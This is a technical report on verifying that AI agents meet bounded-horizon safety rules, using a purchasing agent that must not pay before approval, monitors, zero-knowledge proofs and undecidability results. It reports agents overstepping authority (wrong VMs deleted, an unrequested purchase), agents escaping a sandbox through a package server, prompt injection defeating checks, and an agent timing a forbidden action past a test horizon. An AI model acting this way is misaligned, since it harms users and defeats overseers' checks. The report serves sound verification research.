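# Verifying that AI agents comply with bounded-horizon safety properties, with and without disclosing the model

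## Agents, runs and the problem of checking without disclosure

A bounded-horizon safety property is a requirement that an AI agent does nothing forbidden within a fixed number of steps. For example, a shopping program must not spend money without permission in its first 50 steps. Verifying the property means producing evidence for it that does not rest on the developer's word. Model checking is a standard engineering technique for establishing that a chip design, communication protocol or piece of control software behaves as intended in every case its description allows. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this technique with ordinary testing, which tries only some of the cases.

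Either method is hard to apply to AI agents. An agent's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, called weights, which nobody can read the way they would read a program. The companies that train agents usually keep the weights secret. Checking an agent is therefore hard even with full access, which regulators and customers rarely get.

### Agents, environments and runs

An agent is a program that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to those actions with observations. In current products, a large language model chooses the actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into the language model, a tool runner and a runtime. The tool runner executes calls, such as a database lookup or a refund, and tracks what they change. The runtime extracts the tool calls from the model's text and feeds the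 results back into the model's next input. In this report, the agent consists of the model and the runtime, while the environment includes the tools, the websites behind them and the user.

An agent also includes its written instructions. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.6 system card, the safety document that accompanies the release, that it puts its policy on when to ask the user for confirmation in the system message, a block of text the model receives along with the conversation. Two products with identical weights but different system messages are therefore different agents, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

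A run is one sequence of observations and actions. It starts with an observation $o_0$, typically the user's instruction. The agent chooses an action $a_1$, the environment returns an observation $o_1$, and so on:

$$o_0,\ a_1,\ o_1,\ a_2,\ o_2,\ \dots,\ a_H,\ o_H.$$

The horizon $H$ is the number of interaction steps that a check covers. Many authors call a run a trace or a transcript. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) includes the user's messages, the agent's messages, the tool calls and the tool results in a run, but not the model's internal reasoning. A property of runs therefore concerns what the agent did, not why it did it.

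One agent has a great many possible runs. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same instruction can lead to different actions, and shops and users do not always respond the same way.

### A purchasing agent with one rule

The running example is an agent that buys things online. It must not pay before a person approves, and the horizon is $H = 50$. Written out, the rule is:

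> For every step $t$ from 1 to 50, if $a_t$ is a payment, then some earlier observation $o_s$, with $s < t$, is an approval.

Suppose the user asks for printer paper at under $40. Here are two runs, with each action followed by the environment's answer.

| Step | Complying run | Violating run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | instruction to find and buy printer paper | instruction to find and buy printer paper |
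| 1 | search the shop → list of offers | search the shop → list of offers |
| 2 | fill the cart → total of $36 | fill the cart → total of $36 |
| 3 | request approval for $36 → person approves | pay $36 → receipt |
| 4 | pay $36 → receipt | request approval for $36 → person approves |
| 5–50 | no action | no action |

Both runs contain the same actions in a different order, and the user ends up with the same paper at the same price. The approval at step 4 of the violating run comes too late, because nothing that happens after an unapproved payment can make it an approved one. A filter that checks each call in isolation cannot enforce the rule, because a $36 payment is allowed in one run and forbidden in the other.

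The same order of events matters in real payment systems. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, which illustrate Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a shopping agent assembles a cart and then requests approval through a screen that authenticates the user, for instance with a biometric check. The credential provider creates the token that makes payment possible only after this step. The protocol also lets the user sign a set of limits in advance and leave. The rule above can cover this case if $o_0$ counts as an approval.

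A monitor is a program that reads a run step by step and signals the first violation. For the purchasing agent, it needs three states, *waiting*, *approved* and *violated*, and it starts in *waiting*. An approval then moves it to *approved*, where it stays. A payment before approval moves it to *violated*, where it also stays. A request that the person refuses or ignores leaves the state unchanged. On the complying run, the monitor reaches *approved* at step 3 and stays there after the payment at step 4. On the violating run, it reaches *violated* at step 3, and the later approval has no effect. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the same construction to monitor chatbot conversations. It compiles a formula about the order of events into a finite-state machine that updates its state after each turn. Running such a monitor on a finished run takes little computation, since it has to store only its current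 state.

The three-state rule is deliberately crude and lets one approval permit every later payment in the run. A stricter rule would tie each approval to a payee and an amount. This matters in practice because an agent can have approval for one action and take another. OpenAI describes a case in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The model could not find them where it looked, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking, killing active processes and forcibly removing working copies of code. The simple rule is enough to explain how checking works, and the stricter one only needs a monitor with more memory.

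A monitor's results are only as reliable as the record it reads. Kekatos and colleagues ran an existing monitoring program over recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. They used five rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval", with payments among the risky actions. The rules fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also on 29.3% of its harmless runs, and on 79.2% of the harmless runs in the banking tasks. The recordings contain no approval events, so the monitor in effect flagged any risky action. Kekatos and colleagues also tested a check on where a payee's details had come from, and found that one planted line of text defeated a naive version of it on 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The purchasing agent's runs therefore have to include approvals, and those approvals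 have to arrive through a channel that a web page cannot write to.

A developer can also put the monitor in front of the tools, so that it blocks a forbidden call before it takes effect. Kamath and colleagues built such a system, Agent-C, which checks each proposed call against the run so far and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. On customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Such a blocker gives the developer good reason for confidence, but an outsider still has to trust that the deployed agent contains it and routes every payment through it.

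### What the verifier wants and what the developer keeps back

In cryptographic terms, the developer is the prover, who makes a claim, and a regulator, auditor or customer is the verifier, who checks it. The verifier wants evidence about the agent's behaviour, but the developer does not want to disclose the weights, the prompts or the logs of what users did. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) gives the commercial reason for protecting the weights: training takes enormous computing resources, and the resulting weights are at the core of a company's competitive advantage. The logs are sensitive because they contain other people's purchases and messages. Berrang and colleagues expect the same conflict wherever formal verification becomes a requirement, because traditional methods convince outsiders only if they can see the system's description.

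Relying on the developer's assurances has already gone wrong in the situation the example describes. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, in February 2025 OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator made a $31.43 grocery purchase for a user who had asked only for a price comparison. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before buying. The user was a Washington Post journalist, and in the article, which the NZ Herald also carried, OpenAI conceded that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. The company was looking into why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The user could see the charge but had no way to find out how often Operator failed to ask for confirmation.

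Even if every party is honest, their records may not settle a dispute. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none of them ties the charge to the task the user set. The run, in the sense defined above, is split across three companies. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, but Luitel points out that it would not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across the companies involved.

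Zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic protocols that convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, can provide evidence without handing over the model. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) sets out the usual formulation, in which the prover shows that a public input $x$ and a private witness $w$ satisfy some relation $R$ that a computer could check quickly given both. For the purchasing agent, $x$ would contain the payment rule, the horizon of 50 and a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights and prompts without revealing them. The witness $w$ would contain the weights, the prompts and any private logs.

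In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) showed that no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it will ever misbehave, and then proposed combining finite horizons with zero-knowledge proofs for AI agents. According to a theorem stated in the paper, safety over a fixed horizon has an efficient randomised check and a zero-knowledge proof with a constant number of messages. The verifier would learn only whether the agent is safe.

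### Three claims a developer might prove

"The agent complies with the payment rule" can mean at least three things, and the relation $R$ is different for each. The differences are clear if the purchasing agent has a defect that makes it pay at once and ask afterwards whenever a product page shows a countdown timer. In this example, the agent behaves perfectly on all other pages, and one run in a thousand includes a page with a timer.

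**The single-run claim** is that the committed agent produced one particular recorded run and that the monitor found no violation in it. The defective agent's developer can truthfully make this claim about 999 runs in every thousand. Even if an agent paid without asking half the time, its developer could still easily choose a run with no violation. The claim is useful when the verifier picks the run rather than the developer, as in the dispute over the shirt.

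Both halves of the claim are necessary. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes zkAgent, a system that proves that a specific model produced a given output, and objects that a correct computation can still yield a false answer. Similarly, for payments, a developer could prove correct computation for the violating run in the table as well as for the complying one, so the developer must also prove the monitor's verdict.

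**The sample claim** is that some number of runs, drawn at random in a way the developer could not influence, all complied. It is stronger than the single-run claim because it entails that claim for every run in the sample and is also evidence about the agent's overall failure rate. With the countdown defect, a sample of 100 runs has no failures about 90% of the time ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$), and a sample of 1,000 about 37% of the time. The defective agent may well pass, but an agent that failed in half its runs almost certainly would not. The sample claim does not cover purchases outside the sample, so a customer with a disputed charge still needs the single-run claim about that charge.

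Developers already publish test figures that resemble sample claims, but the developer runs the tests and the reader has to trust the result. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have, and in 100% of those involving a financial transaction. OpenAI considers the 91.0% figure an underestimate. Even with a perfect score, the agent could still have a countdown defect if none of the test pages had a countdown.

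The conditions under which runs are sampled also matter. In the AgentDojo recordings that Kekatos and colleagues used, attackers got GPT-4o, running without defences, to carry out the planted task in 1,931 of 6,680 attempts. Newer models resist much better. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol a robustness score of 0.910 against known attacks planted in search results and tool outputs, compared with 0.423 for GPT-5.1. But a purchasing agent that its developer has sampled only with honest shops could still be easily manipulated by a dishonest one, and sampling it with more honest shops would not reveal this.

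**The every-run claim** is that no run of the agent, in any of the environments the claim covers, reaches a violation within 50 steps. The defective agent fails it because a single page with a countdown timer is a counterexample, however rare such pages are. An agent that satisfies the every-run claim passes every possible sample, and each of its recorded runs also complies, provided that the run came from the same agent in an environment the claim covers. Model checking can establish this kind of claim, but testing cannot. It is also by far the hardest claim to establish directly. If the environment could respond to each action in only two ways, 50 steps would allow $2^{50}$ sequences of responses, more than a thousand trillion, and a real shop can respond in many more ways.

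## Which safety properties a finite horizon can settle

The claim about every run of the purchasing agent only covers steps up to 50. The effect of this limit depends on what a violation of the requirement looks like. For some requirements, nothing is lost. For others, the limit leaves later steps unchecked or replaces the requirement with a different one.

### Bad prefixes

In 1977 Leslie Lamport described a safety property as one requiring that a bad thing never happens. A liveness property requires that a good thing eventually happens, for example that a request gets an answer. Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact in *Defining liveness* (1985).

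Treat every run as infinite by letting an agent that has finished take "no action" forever. A property $P$ is then a set of infinite runs, namely those that comply. Write $x_{\le n}$ for the first $n$ steps of a run $x$. $P$ is a safety property if every run outside it goes wrong at some finite point and no continuation can repair it:

$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n\ \forall y:\ x_{\le n}\,y \notin P.$$

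The beginning $x_{\le n}$ is called a bad prefix. In the violating run of the printer-paper example, steps 0 to 3 form one, because they contain a payment and no approval. A liveness property has no bad prefixes. Every finite beginning $u$ has some continuation that complies:

$$\forall u\ \exists y:\ u\,y \in P.$$

Many ordinary requirements combine safety and liveness. In "Pays only after approval, and eventually sends the user a receipt", the first clause is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be expressed as the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

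A monitor for a safety property should signal as soon as the run so far is a bad prefix. The three-state monitor does this for the crude payment rule, under which one approval covers all later payments. A stricter rule lets each approval cover one payment of one amount to one payee, and its monitor works as follows:

- It starts with an empty list of approvals and a step counter at 0.
- When the person approves a payment of $v$ to payee $k$, it adds the pair $(k, v)$ to the list.
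- When the agent pays $v$ to $k$, it looks for $(k, v)$ on the list. If the pair is there, the monitor crosses it off. If not, the monitor signals a violation and stops.
- If the counter reaches 50 without a violation, it reports compliance.

On the complying run this monitor accepts the $36 payment at step 4. It would flag a second $36 payment at step 5, which the three-state monitor would let through. Only the last rule comes from the horizon. Without it, the monitor could never report compliance, because an unapproved payment might always come next.

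Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studied monitors that remember names and amounts and act as gates in front of an agent's tools. One policy caps the total an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day, which takes one counter per recipient and day. Ray proved that a gate that leaves compliant runs untouched can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise which beginnings of a run are still good. Such a gate cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If it lets a payment through, it cannot take the payment back when no confirmation comes, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops an agent that would have confirmed it.

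A violation can happen at a definite step and still be hard to spot. Another of Ray's policies forbids emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. That is a safety property, but only a fallible classifier can judge whether a message contains personal data.

### What a cut does to six requirements

| Requirement | What shows a violation | Effect of a cut at $H = 50$ |
|---|---|---|
| Never pays without approval | one payment in one run | weakens it: later steps go unchecked |
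| Answers within 20 steps | 20 steps without an answer | preserves it for requests made by step 30 |
| Eventually answers | nothing finite | changes it into a deadline |
| The report does not depend on a secret | a comparison of two runs | changes it: misses some leaks, rejects some compliant agents |
| Does not gradually erode oversight | a total that builds up over many steps | weakens it, most of all for slow erosion |
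| Every sub-agent it creates also complies | a violation by a sub-agent | weakens it or leaves no fixed horizon, depending on whose steps count |

**Payments.** Any violation the 50-step check finds is also a violation of the full rule. The check leaves out only what happens after step 50, so if the product shuts the agent down at that point, the bounded rule is equivalent to the full rule.

A deadline such as "answers within 20 steps" is a safety property rather than a liveness property, because 20 steps without an answer after a request form a bad prefix. If the only request arrives at step 0, any horizon of 20 or more preserves the whole requirement. If a request arrives at step 35, the agent has until step 55 to answer, so a check that ends at step 50 with the request still unanswered cannot determine whether the agent meets the deadline.

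**Eventual answers.** No finite run can violate the requirement that an agent eventually answer, so every agent satisfies "no violation within 50 steps". To be useful, the bounded version has to be "answers within 50 steps", which is stricter because an agent that answers at step 51 meets the original requirement but fails this one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) also has to limit the number of inputs, since the original requirement covers every request anyone might make, and a program can answer every tested request promptly but hang forever on an untested one.

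**Secrets.** Suppose the purchasing agent's messages to a shop must not depend on the user's spending limit. A violation is a difference between two runs, so no single run can show one. Pérez-Acle runs a program once with each of two secrets and compares everything it publishes, ignoring timing. If the runs are cut off at a finite horizon, the check compares two unfinished lists. It can miss a leak that comes after the cut, and it can wrongly reject a program that publishes the same values in both runs but more slowly in one. A more lenient check could flag only different values at the same position in the two lists, but it would pass a program that publishes under one secret and stays silent under the other. A language model's wording also varies at random even when the secret stays the same, so the comparison has to hold the random choices fixed or compare probabilities.

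**Oversight.** Nayebi models gradual loss of control with a meter $L_t$ that runs from 0 to 1 and moves with each action $a_t$:

$$L_{t+1} = \min\{1,\ L_t + \eta(a_t) + \xi_t\}.$$

Here $\eta(a_t) \ge 0$ is the risk score that the designer assigns to the action, and $\xi_t$ is random noise with mean zero. An agent complies if no action raises the expected meter reading above what doing nothing would give. This rule bans every action with a positive score as long as the meter is below 1. Such a ban is an ordinary safety property, and a cut weakens it in the same way as the payment rule.

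A designer who wants to tolerate small risks might cap the total instead. Suppose the cap is 0.6, each action adds 0.01, and there is no noise. The meter then reads 0.50 at step 50 and exceeds the cap at step 61. A 50-step check would catch an agent that erodes oversight quickly but pass this one, although the requirement was meant to prevent slow erosion. Nayebi also gives an upper bound of $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$ on the probability that the meter exceeds a level $\lambda$ within $T$ rounds, for an agent that commits no other failure. For $\lambda = 0.5$ and $T = 50$, the bound is 99.75%, which provides almost no assurance. The verifier also has to accept the designer's risk scores, which no record of a run can confirm.

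**Sub-agents.** Nayebi requires every sub-agent to comply "at all future rounds". If a 50-step check counts the parent's steps, a sub-agent created at step 49 is checked for only one step. If each sub-agent gets 50 steps of its own, each can create another at its 49th step, so the chain can continue forever and the check no longer has a fixed horizon. A developer can avoid this by allowing the agent to start only exact copies of itself, instructions included, or agents from an approved list. Starting any other agent is then a bad event at a definite step. Nayebi's design similarly makes sub-agents inherit the parent's values, though Nayebi warns that attackers could overwrite them.

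### Why no program can check every agent without a horizon

Without a horizon, no program can decide for every agent whether that agent will ever break a safety property. The proof uses Alan Turing's result about the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops.

Suppose a program $D$, given any program $e$ and input $w$, always finishes and correctly outputs whether $e$ halts on $w$. We could then build a program $G$ that, on input $n$, uses $D$ to check whether program number $n$ halts on input $n$. $G$ loops forever if $D$ outputs yes and halts if $D$ outputs no. When $G$ runs on its own number, either output from $D$ is wrong, so $D$ cannot exist.

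Nayebi's Proposition 4 extends this to agents. For the purchasing rule, we can build an agent from any program $M$. The agent simulates $M$ one step at a time, takes no action during the simulation, and pays without approval if $M$ halts. In an environment that does nothing, this agent violates the rule exactly when $M$ halts, so a checker that worked for every agent would solve the halting problem.

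Such an agent can be short and simple. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still open when the paper appeared. Anyone can read the code, but certifying that it is safe means proving the conjecture. The program passed all the bounded tests, which ran for up to a million steps.

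### Watching can confirm violations but not compliance

It is easier to show that an agent can break a safety property than to show that it can't. If it can, a search through its possible runs at increasing lengths will eventually find a run that does, and anyone can check the finite record of that run. If it can't, the search continues forever without confirming that the agent is safe.

Pérez-Acle calls a set of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts a non-member. Theorem 1 of the paper states that the set of unsafe programs is confirmable and the set of safe programs is not. If both were confirmable, running the two procedures side by side until either accepted would decide whether any given program is safe.

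For secrets and eventual answers, the theorem shows that neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed. Consider a program that publishes 0 at once under the first secret, but under the second publishes 0 only after $M$ halts. It leaks exactly when $M$ never halts, so a procedure that could confirm every leak could also confirm that programs never halt. The same argument applies to eventual answers, because a program that answers requests only after $M$ halts fails to answer exactly when $M$ never halts.

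Accepting more kinds of safety proof does not enable a certifier to approve every safe program. For any certifier that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for the certifier's approval of that same program and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Approval would make the program unsafe, so the certifier never approves it, and the program stays safe because there is no approval to find. For the four certifiers Pérez-Acle tried, this program was fewer than 1,000 characters longer than the certifier.

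Logicians write $\Sigma_1$ for a statement that some finite object passes a check, and $\Pi_1$ for a statement that every finite object does. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains that "this program can violate the rule" is $\Sigma_1$, with the violating run as the object, and "this program is safe" is $\Pi_1$.

Nayebi's Corollary 1 states this backwards. It concerns agents that can consult an oracle, a source of answers that stands in for an oversight method such as a debate between AI systems. The corollary places the set of misbehaving agents at level $\Pi_{k+1}$, where $k$ measures how powerful the oracle is. But the formula in the proof, "for every time $t$, no violation has occurred by $t$", describes the compliant agents. The set of compliant agents therefore belongs at $\Pi_{k+1}$, and the set of misbehaving agents at $\Sigma_{k+1}$.

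The case with no oracle, $k = 0$, shows that the printed version cannot be right. The set of misbehaving agents is then $\Sigma_1$. If it were also $\Pi_1$, it would be decidable, which contradicts Nayebi's Proposition 4. The corollary's main conclusion, undecidability, still holds after the correction. The correction matters in practice because the printed version would imply that a long enough search can confirm compliance.

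### Agents that always stop

One reply is that nobody has to accept arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes computing. If its input is $L$ bits long, a checker can try all $2^L$ inputs and pass each output to a "judge" program that accepts or rejects it. Whether the judge accepts every output is therefore decidable, although the check would take far too long for any realistic $L$. An agent, however, calls the network in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues restore decidability by adding a step counter that forces the agent into a final state. They make clear that the agent may still be unsafe, and that the counter only makes it possible to find out.

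In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers that the restriction only moves the difficulty, because an agent that rewrites itself might turn into any configuration of hardware and surroundings and so needs a guarantee that covers all of them. The argument represents each configuration as a finite structure. An exhaustive search can settle whether a safety property holds in one such structure, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can even list the statements that hold in all of them. This is because logical formulas can encode computations: for each program there is a formula that some finite structure satisfies exactly when the program halts.

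Gumbau Mezquita and Melo et al. can both be right. Melo et al. describe the case where a developer fixes the weights, the prompts and the horizon, which leaves one finite system to check. Gumbau Mezquita's objection applies if the developer wants one certificate to cover every future version of the agent. In practice, a developer who updates the weights needs to check the agent again.

Even if a single agent always halts, its compliance can be undecidable when its observations can be of any length. In an example adapted from Pérez-Acle, the purchasing agent reads a web page of $n$ characters and simulates $M$ for $n$ steps. If $M$ halts in that time, the agent pays without approval; otherwise it stops. The agent always finishes within a couple of interaction steps. It complies on every possible page exactly when $M$ never halts, so checking such agents is again as hard as the halting problem.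 Melo and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the input length, but their broader claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too is false without that condition.

A horizon of 50 interaction steps therefore makes the every-run claim decidable only if each step also has a fixed limit on how much the agent reads and computes. If the environment is also a program, it needs the same limits. Language models come close to meeting this condition because they read a limited amount of text at a time and the software around them cuts off their output after a set length. An agent that writes and runs its own code also needs a time limit on that code. With these limits, there are finitely many runs, so a checker could in principle try them all, though the number may be astronomical.

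### Proving one particular agent safe

Undecidability means that no single procedure can judge every agent correctly, but, as Kang and Kim stress, one can still prove that a particular program is safe. The usual proof uses an invariant, a fact about the program's state that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out a violation.

Suppose all the purchasing agent's payments go through a blocker, like Agent-C, that keeps one flag. The flag is initially off and switches on when an approval arrives. The blocker forwards a payment only while the flag is on. The invariant is that every payment sent so far came after an approval, and that the flag is on only if an approval has arrived.

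At the start there are no payments and the flag is off, so both parts hold. An approval switches the flag on, which keeps the second part true. The blocker forwards a payment only when the flag is on, and the flag is on only after an approval has arrived, so the first part stays true. Nothing else changes the flag or sends a payment. By induction, the crude payment rule holds for runs of any length, whatever the language model does, so the proof requires neither a horizon nor the weights.

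It does need every payment to go through the blocker, and that assumption can fail. Kang and Kim recount that in July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment that OpenAI had tested and validated. Their way out was the server that supplied software packages, since no other part of the environment could reach the internet, even in a restricted way. Roughly 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim conclude that a sandbox replaces one $\Pi_1$ statement (the program inside is safe) with another (no path leads around the monitor).

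A regulator can still work within these limits by accepting only agents that come with a proof. Pérez-Acle notes that Linux already treats small extension programs this way. Its eBPF verifier accepts those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are harmless.

### How often a short test misses a violation

The impossibility results rely on specially built programs. To see how ordinary programs behave, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones for a simple machine, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, and ran them for 4 to 4,096 steps. A step here is one machine instruction, far smaller than one of the purchasing agent's interactions. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. For the longest programs, the table gives the share of unsafe ones that the test wrongly passed.

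| Horizon (machine steps) | Unsafe 24-instruction programs missed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |
| 64 | two programs in the whole sample |
| 128 or more | none |

Most unsafe programs committed their first violation early, with the median between steps 2 and 6 at every program length. Longer programs took longer to commit one, and at 8 steps the test caught every unsafe program of 4 instructions. Pérez-Acle excluded programs that no method could show to be safe or unsafe, which may have removed some of the slowest to commit a violation.

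From 64 steps on, lengthening the horizon did not reduce the rate at which the test for secrets wrongly rejected compliant programs. The rate was between 0.03% and 0.37%, depending on program length. The test rejected 5,433 compliant programs at 1,024 steps and 5,434 at 4,096. Each of these programs published the same endless sequence under both secrets, but at different speeds, so its two lists of outputs differed when the runs were cut off. The test made no errors on compliant programs whose two runs both finished within the horizon.

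The behavior of random programs is weak evidence about a program designed to wait. Pérez-Acle also describes a program that counts down from a chosen number $d$ and performs the forbidden operation at step $2d + 3$. With $d = 24$, it passes a 50-step test and performs the operation at step 51. For any fixed horizon, a large enough $d$ delays the operation until after the test ends, and a deployed agent could delay a forbidden action in the same way.

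## How hard exact checking is once the horizon is fixed

With a 50-step horizon and limits on each step, an exact check of the purchasing agent always finishes, but it may take far too long.

Fixing the horizon can make an undecidable question decidable. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) shows that when a neural network controls another system in a loop, it is undecidable whether the loop ever reaches a given set of states. This holds even when the weights are whole numbers, there is only one starting state and the controlled system is trivial. A network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers is enough. With a horizon of 50 steps, anyone can settle the question for a given network by running the loop for 50 steps from that starting state.

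### Checking a single run

Once the agent, the environment's responses and all random choices are fixed, only one run is possible. A checker can replay it for $H$ steps with the monitor attached. For the purchasing agent, this takes 50 calls to the language model and 50 updates of the monitor, so the check takes about as much computation as the run itself.

A quicker check might read the program instead of running it. Theorem 3 in Pérez-Acle's paper shows that no checker can do this for every program and always be right. Let $T$ be a time limit in machine steps. Suppose a checker $D$ takes any program and any $T$, and always determines correctly whether the program performs a forbidden operation within $T$ steps. We can then build a program $d_T$ that does the following:

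1. It runs $D$ on its own code with the limit $T$. (A standard theorem lets a program refer to its own code.)
2. If $D$ approves, it performs the forbidden operation.
3. If $D$ rejects, it stops without performing it.

Any verdict that arrives early is wrong. $D$ can be right about $d_T$ only if its verdict comes too late for $d_T$ to act on it within $T$ steps. In symbols,

$$c_D\, g(t + \ell) \ \ge\ T - c_0,$$

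where $t$ is the time $D$ takes on $d_T$, $\ell$ is the length of its input, $g$ is the slowdown from running one program inside another, and $c_D$ and $c_0$ are constants. On a standard model of a computer the slowdown is only a constant factor, so $t$ must be at least a fixed fraction of $T$. The program $d_T$ itself is short, with a length that grows only like $\log T$.

Pérez-Acle also ran this construction against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole run took $T + 1$ steps and was right every time. Each of the seven faster checkers was wrong, at every limit, about the program built against it. One of them simulated the first half of the run and approved the program, which then performed the forbidden operation at step $T/2 + 3$.

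The theorem matters little for one run of 50 interactions, since replaying the run is feasible, but it matters more when the time limit is enormous. A machine with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ configurations, so if it has done nothing forbidden in $2^m$ steps, it has started to repeat itself and will never do anything forbidden. Checking such machines without a horizon is therefore the same as checking them with $T = 2^m$, and an exact checker needs on the order of $2^m$ steps for some program of about $m$ bits. The checker also needs roughly $m$ bits of memory, so a small checker can't be right about every larger machine.

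A checker can avoid the bound by sometimes declining to answer. Pérez-Acle tested such methods on all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language. They determined whether 98.2% of the programs were safe, with no mistakes. A language model that reviews code before the code runs is also fast, but the theorem implies that it must err or abstain on some programs. The theorem also requires a program that can run the checker that evaluates it. An agent that writes and executes code can run its checker if it has enough time, but one pass through a fixed network cannot run a checker that needs more computation than the network performs.

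### Horizons that are short to write and long to run

Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input, so replaying $H$ steps takes exponential time when $H$ is written in binary. Writing 50 in binary takes six digits, and each extra digit doubles the largest possible horizon. An agent that takes a million actions a second for ten years takes about $3 \times 10^{14}$ steps, which has only 49 binary digits.

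No method avoids this much computation in general. Pérez-Acle points out that checking a program for $T$ steps, where $T$ is written in binary, is complete for exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it, which makes it among the hardest in the class.

Choosing good actions runs into the same difficulty. A Markov decision process is a model that lists a system's states, the available actions and the probability of each next state. Value iteration finds the best actions for $n$ steps by working backwards from the last step, making one pass over the list for each. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) settled a question open since 1987 by proving that computing the best policy is complete for exponential time when $n$ is written in binary.

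The usual remedy is to require that $H$ be at most polynomial in the size of the agent's description, for example at most $n^2$ for a description of $n$ bits. The 50-step purchasing agent easily meets this requirement. With $H$ bounded this way, replaying one run takes polynomial time, and any remaining difficulty comes from the number of possible runs.

### An agent with a formula inside

Suppose a shop's page lists $n$ products, each of which is in stock with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Write $x_i$ for "product $i$ is in stock". The purchasing agent reads the page and evaluates a Boolean formula $\varphi$, an expression that combines the $x_i$ with "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "not" ($\neg$). If $\varphi$ is true, the agent pays at once. Otherwise it asks for approval first. Its violation probability is

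$$p = \frac{\text{number of stock patterns that satisfy } \varphi}{2^n}.$$

With three products, take

$$\varphi = x_1 \wedge (\neg x_1 \vee x_2) \wedge (\neg x_2 \vee \neg x_3).$$

The first part requires product 1 to be in stock. Given that, the second part requires product 2 to be in stock, and the third then requires product 3 to be out of stock. Only one of the eight patterns satisfies the formula, so $p = 1/8$. If the developer adds the clause $(\neg x_2 \vee x_3)$, product 3 must be both in stock and out of stock, so no pattern satisfies the new formula and the agent is safe.

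A checker can try eight patterns by hand, but with 100 products there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. If exactly one of them satisfies the formula, $p = 2^{-100}$. Running this agent a million times a second since the Big Bang would have given roughly a one in three million chance of seeing it misbehave. Random testing is efficient under a gap promise, the assumption that $p$ is either zero or at least some stated threshold. This agent violates any such promise once $n$ is large enough.

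The agent is safe exactly when $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, so a fast exact safety check for agents would also be a fast test for unsatisfiability. The difficulty doesn't come from secrecy or a long horizon, because the checker can read all of the code and any violation happens at the second step.

### How the question changes the cost

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Unsatisfiability is the standard example of a coNP-complete problem. Checking whether every run complies is in coNP because one violating run proves that the answer is no. Random choices and inputs from the environment play the same role here, since either can lead to the violating run.

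Exact checking is hard even for a single pass through a network. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) considers networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. It shows that deciding whether some allowed input produces an output in a given forbidden set is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, once we guess which units pass their number on and which output zero, what remains is a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. But a network with $k$ units has up to $2^k$ such patterns.

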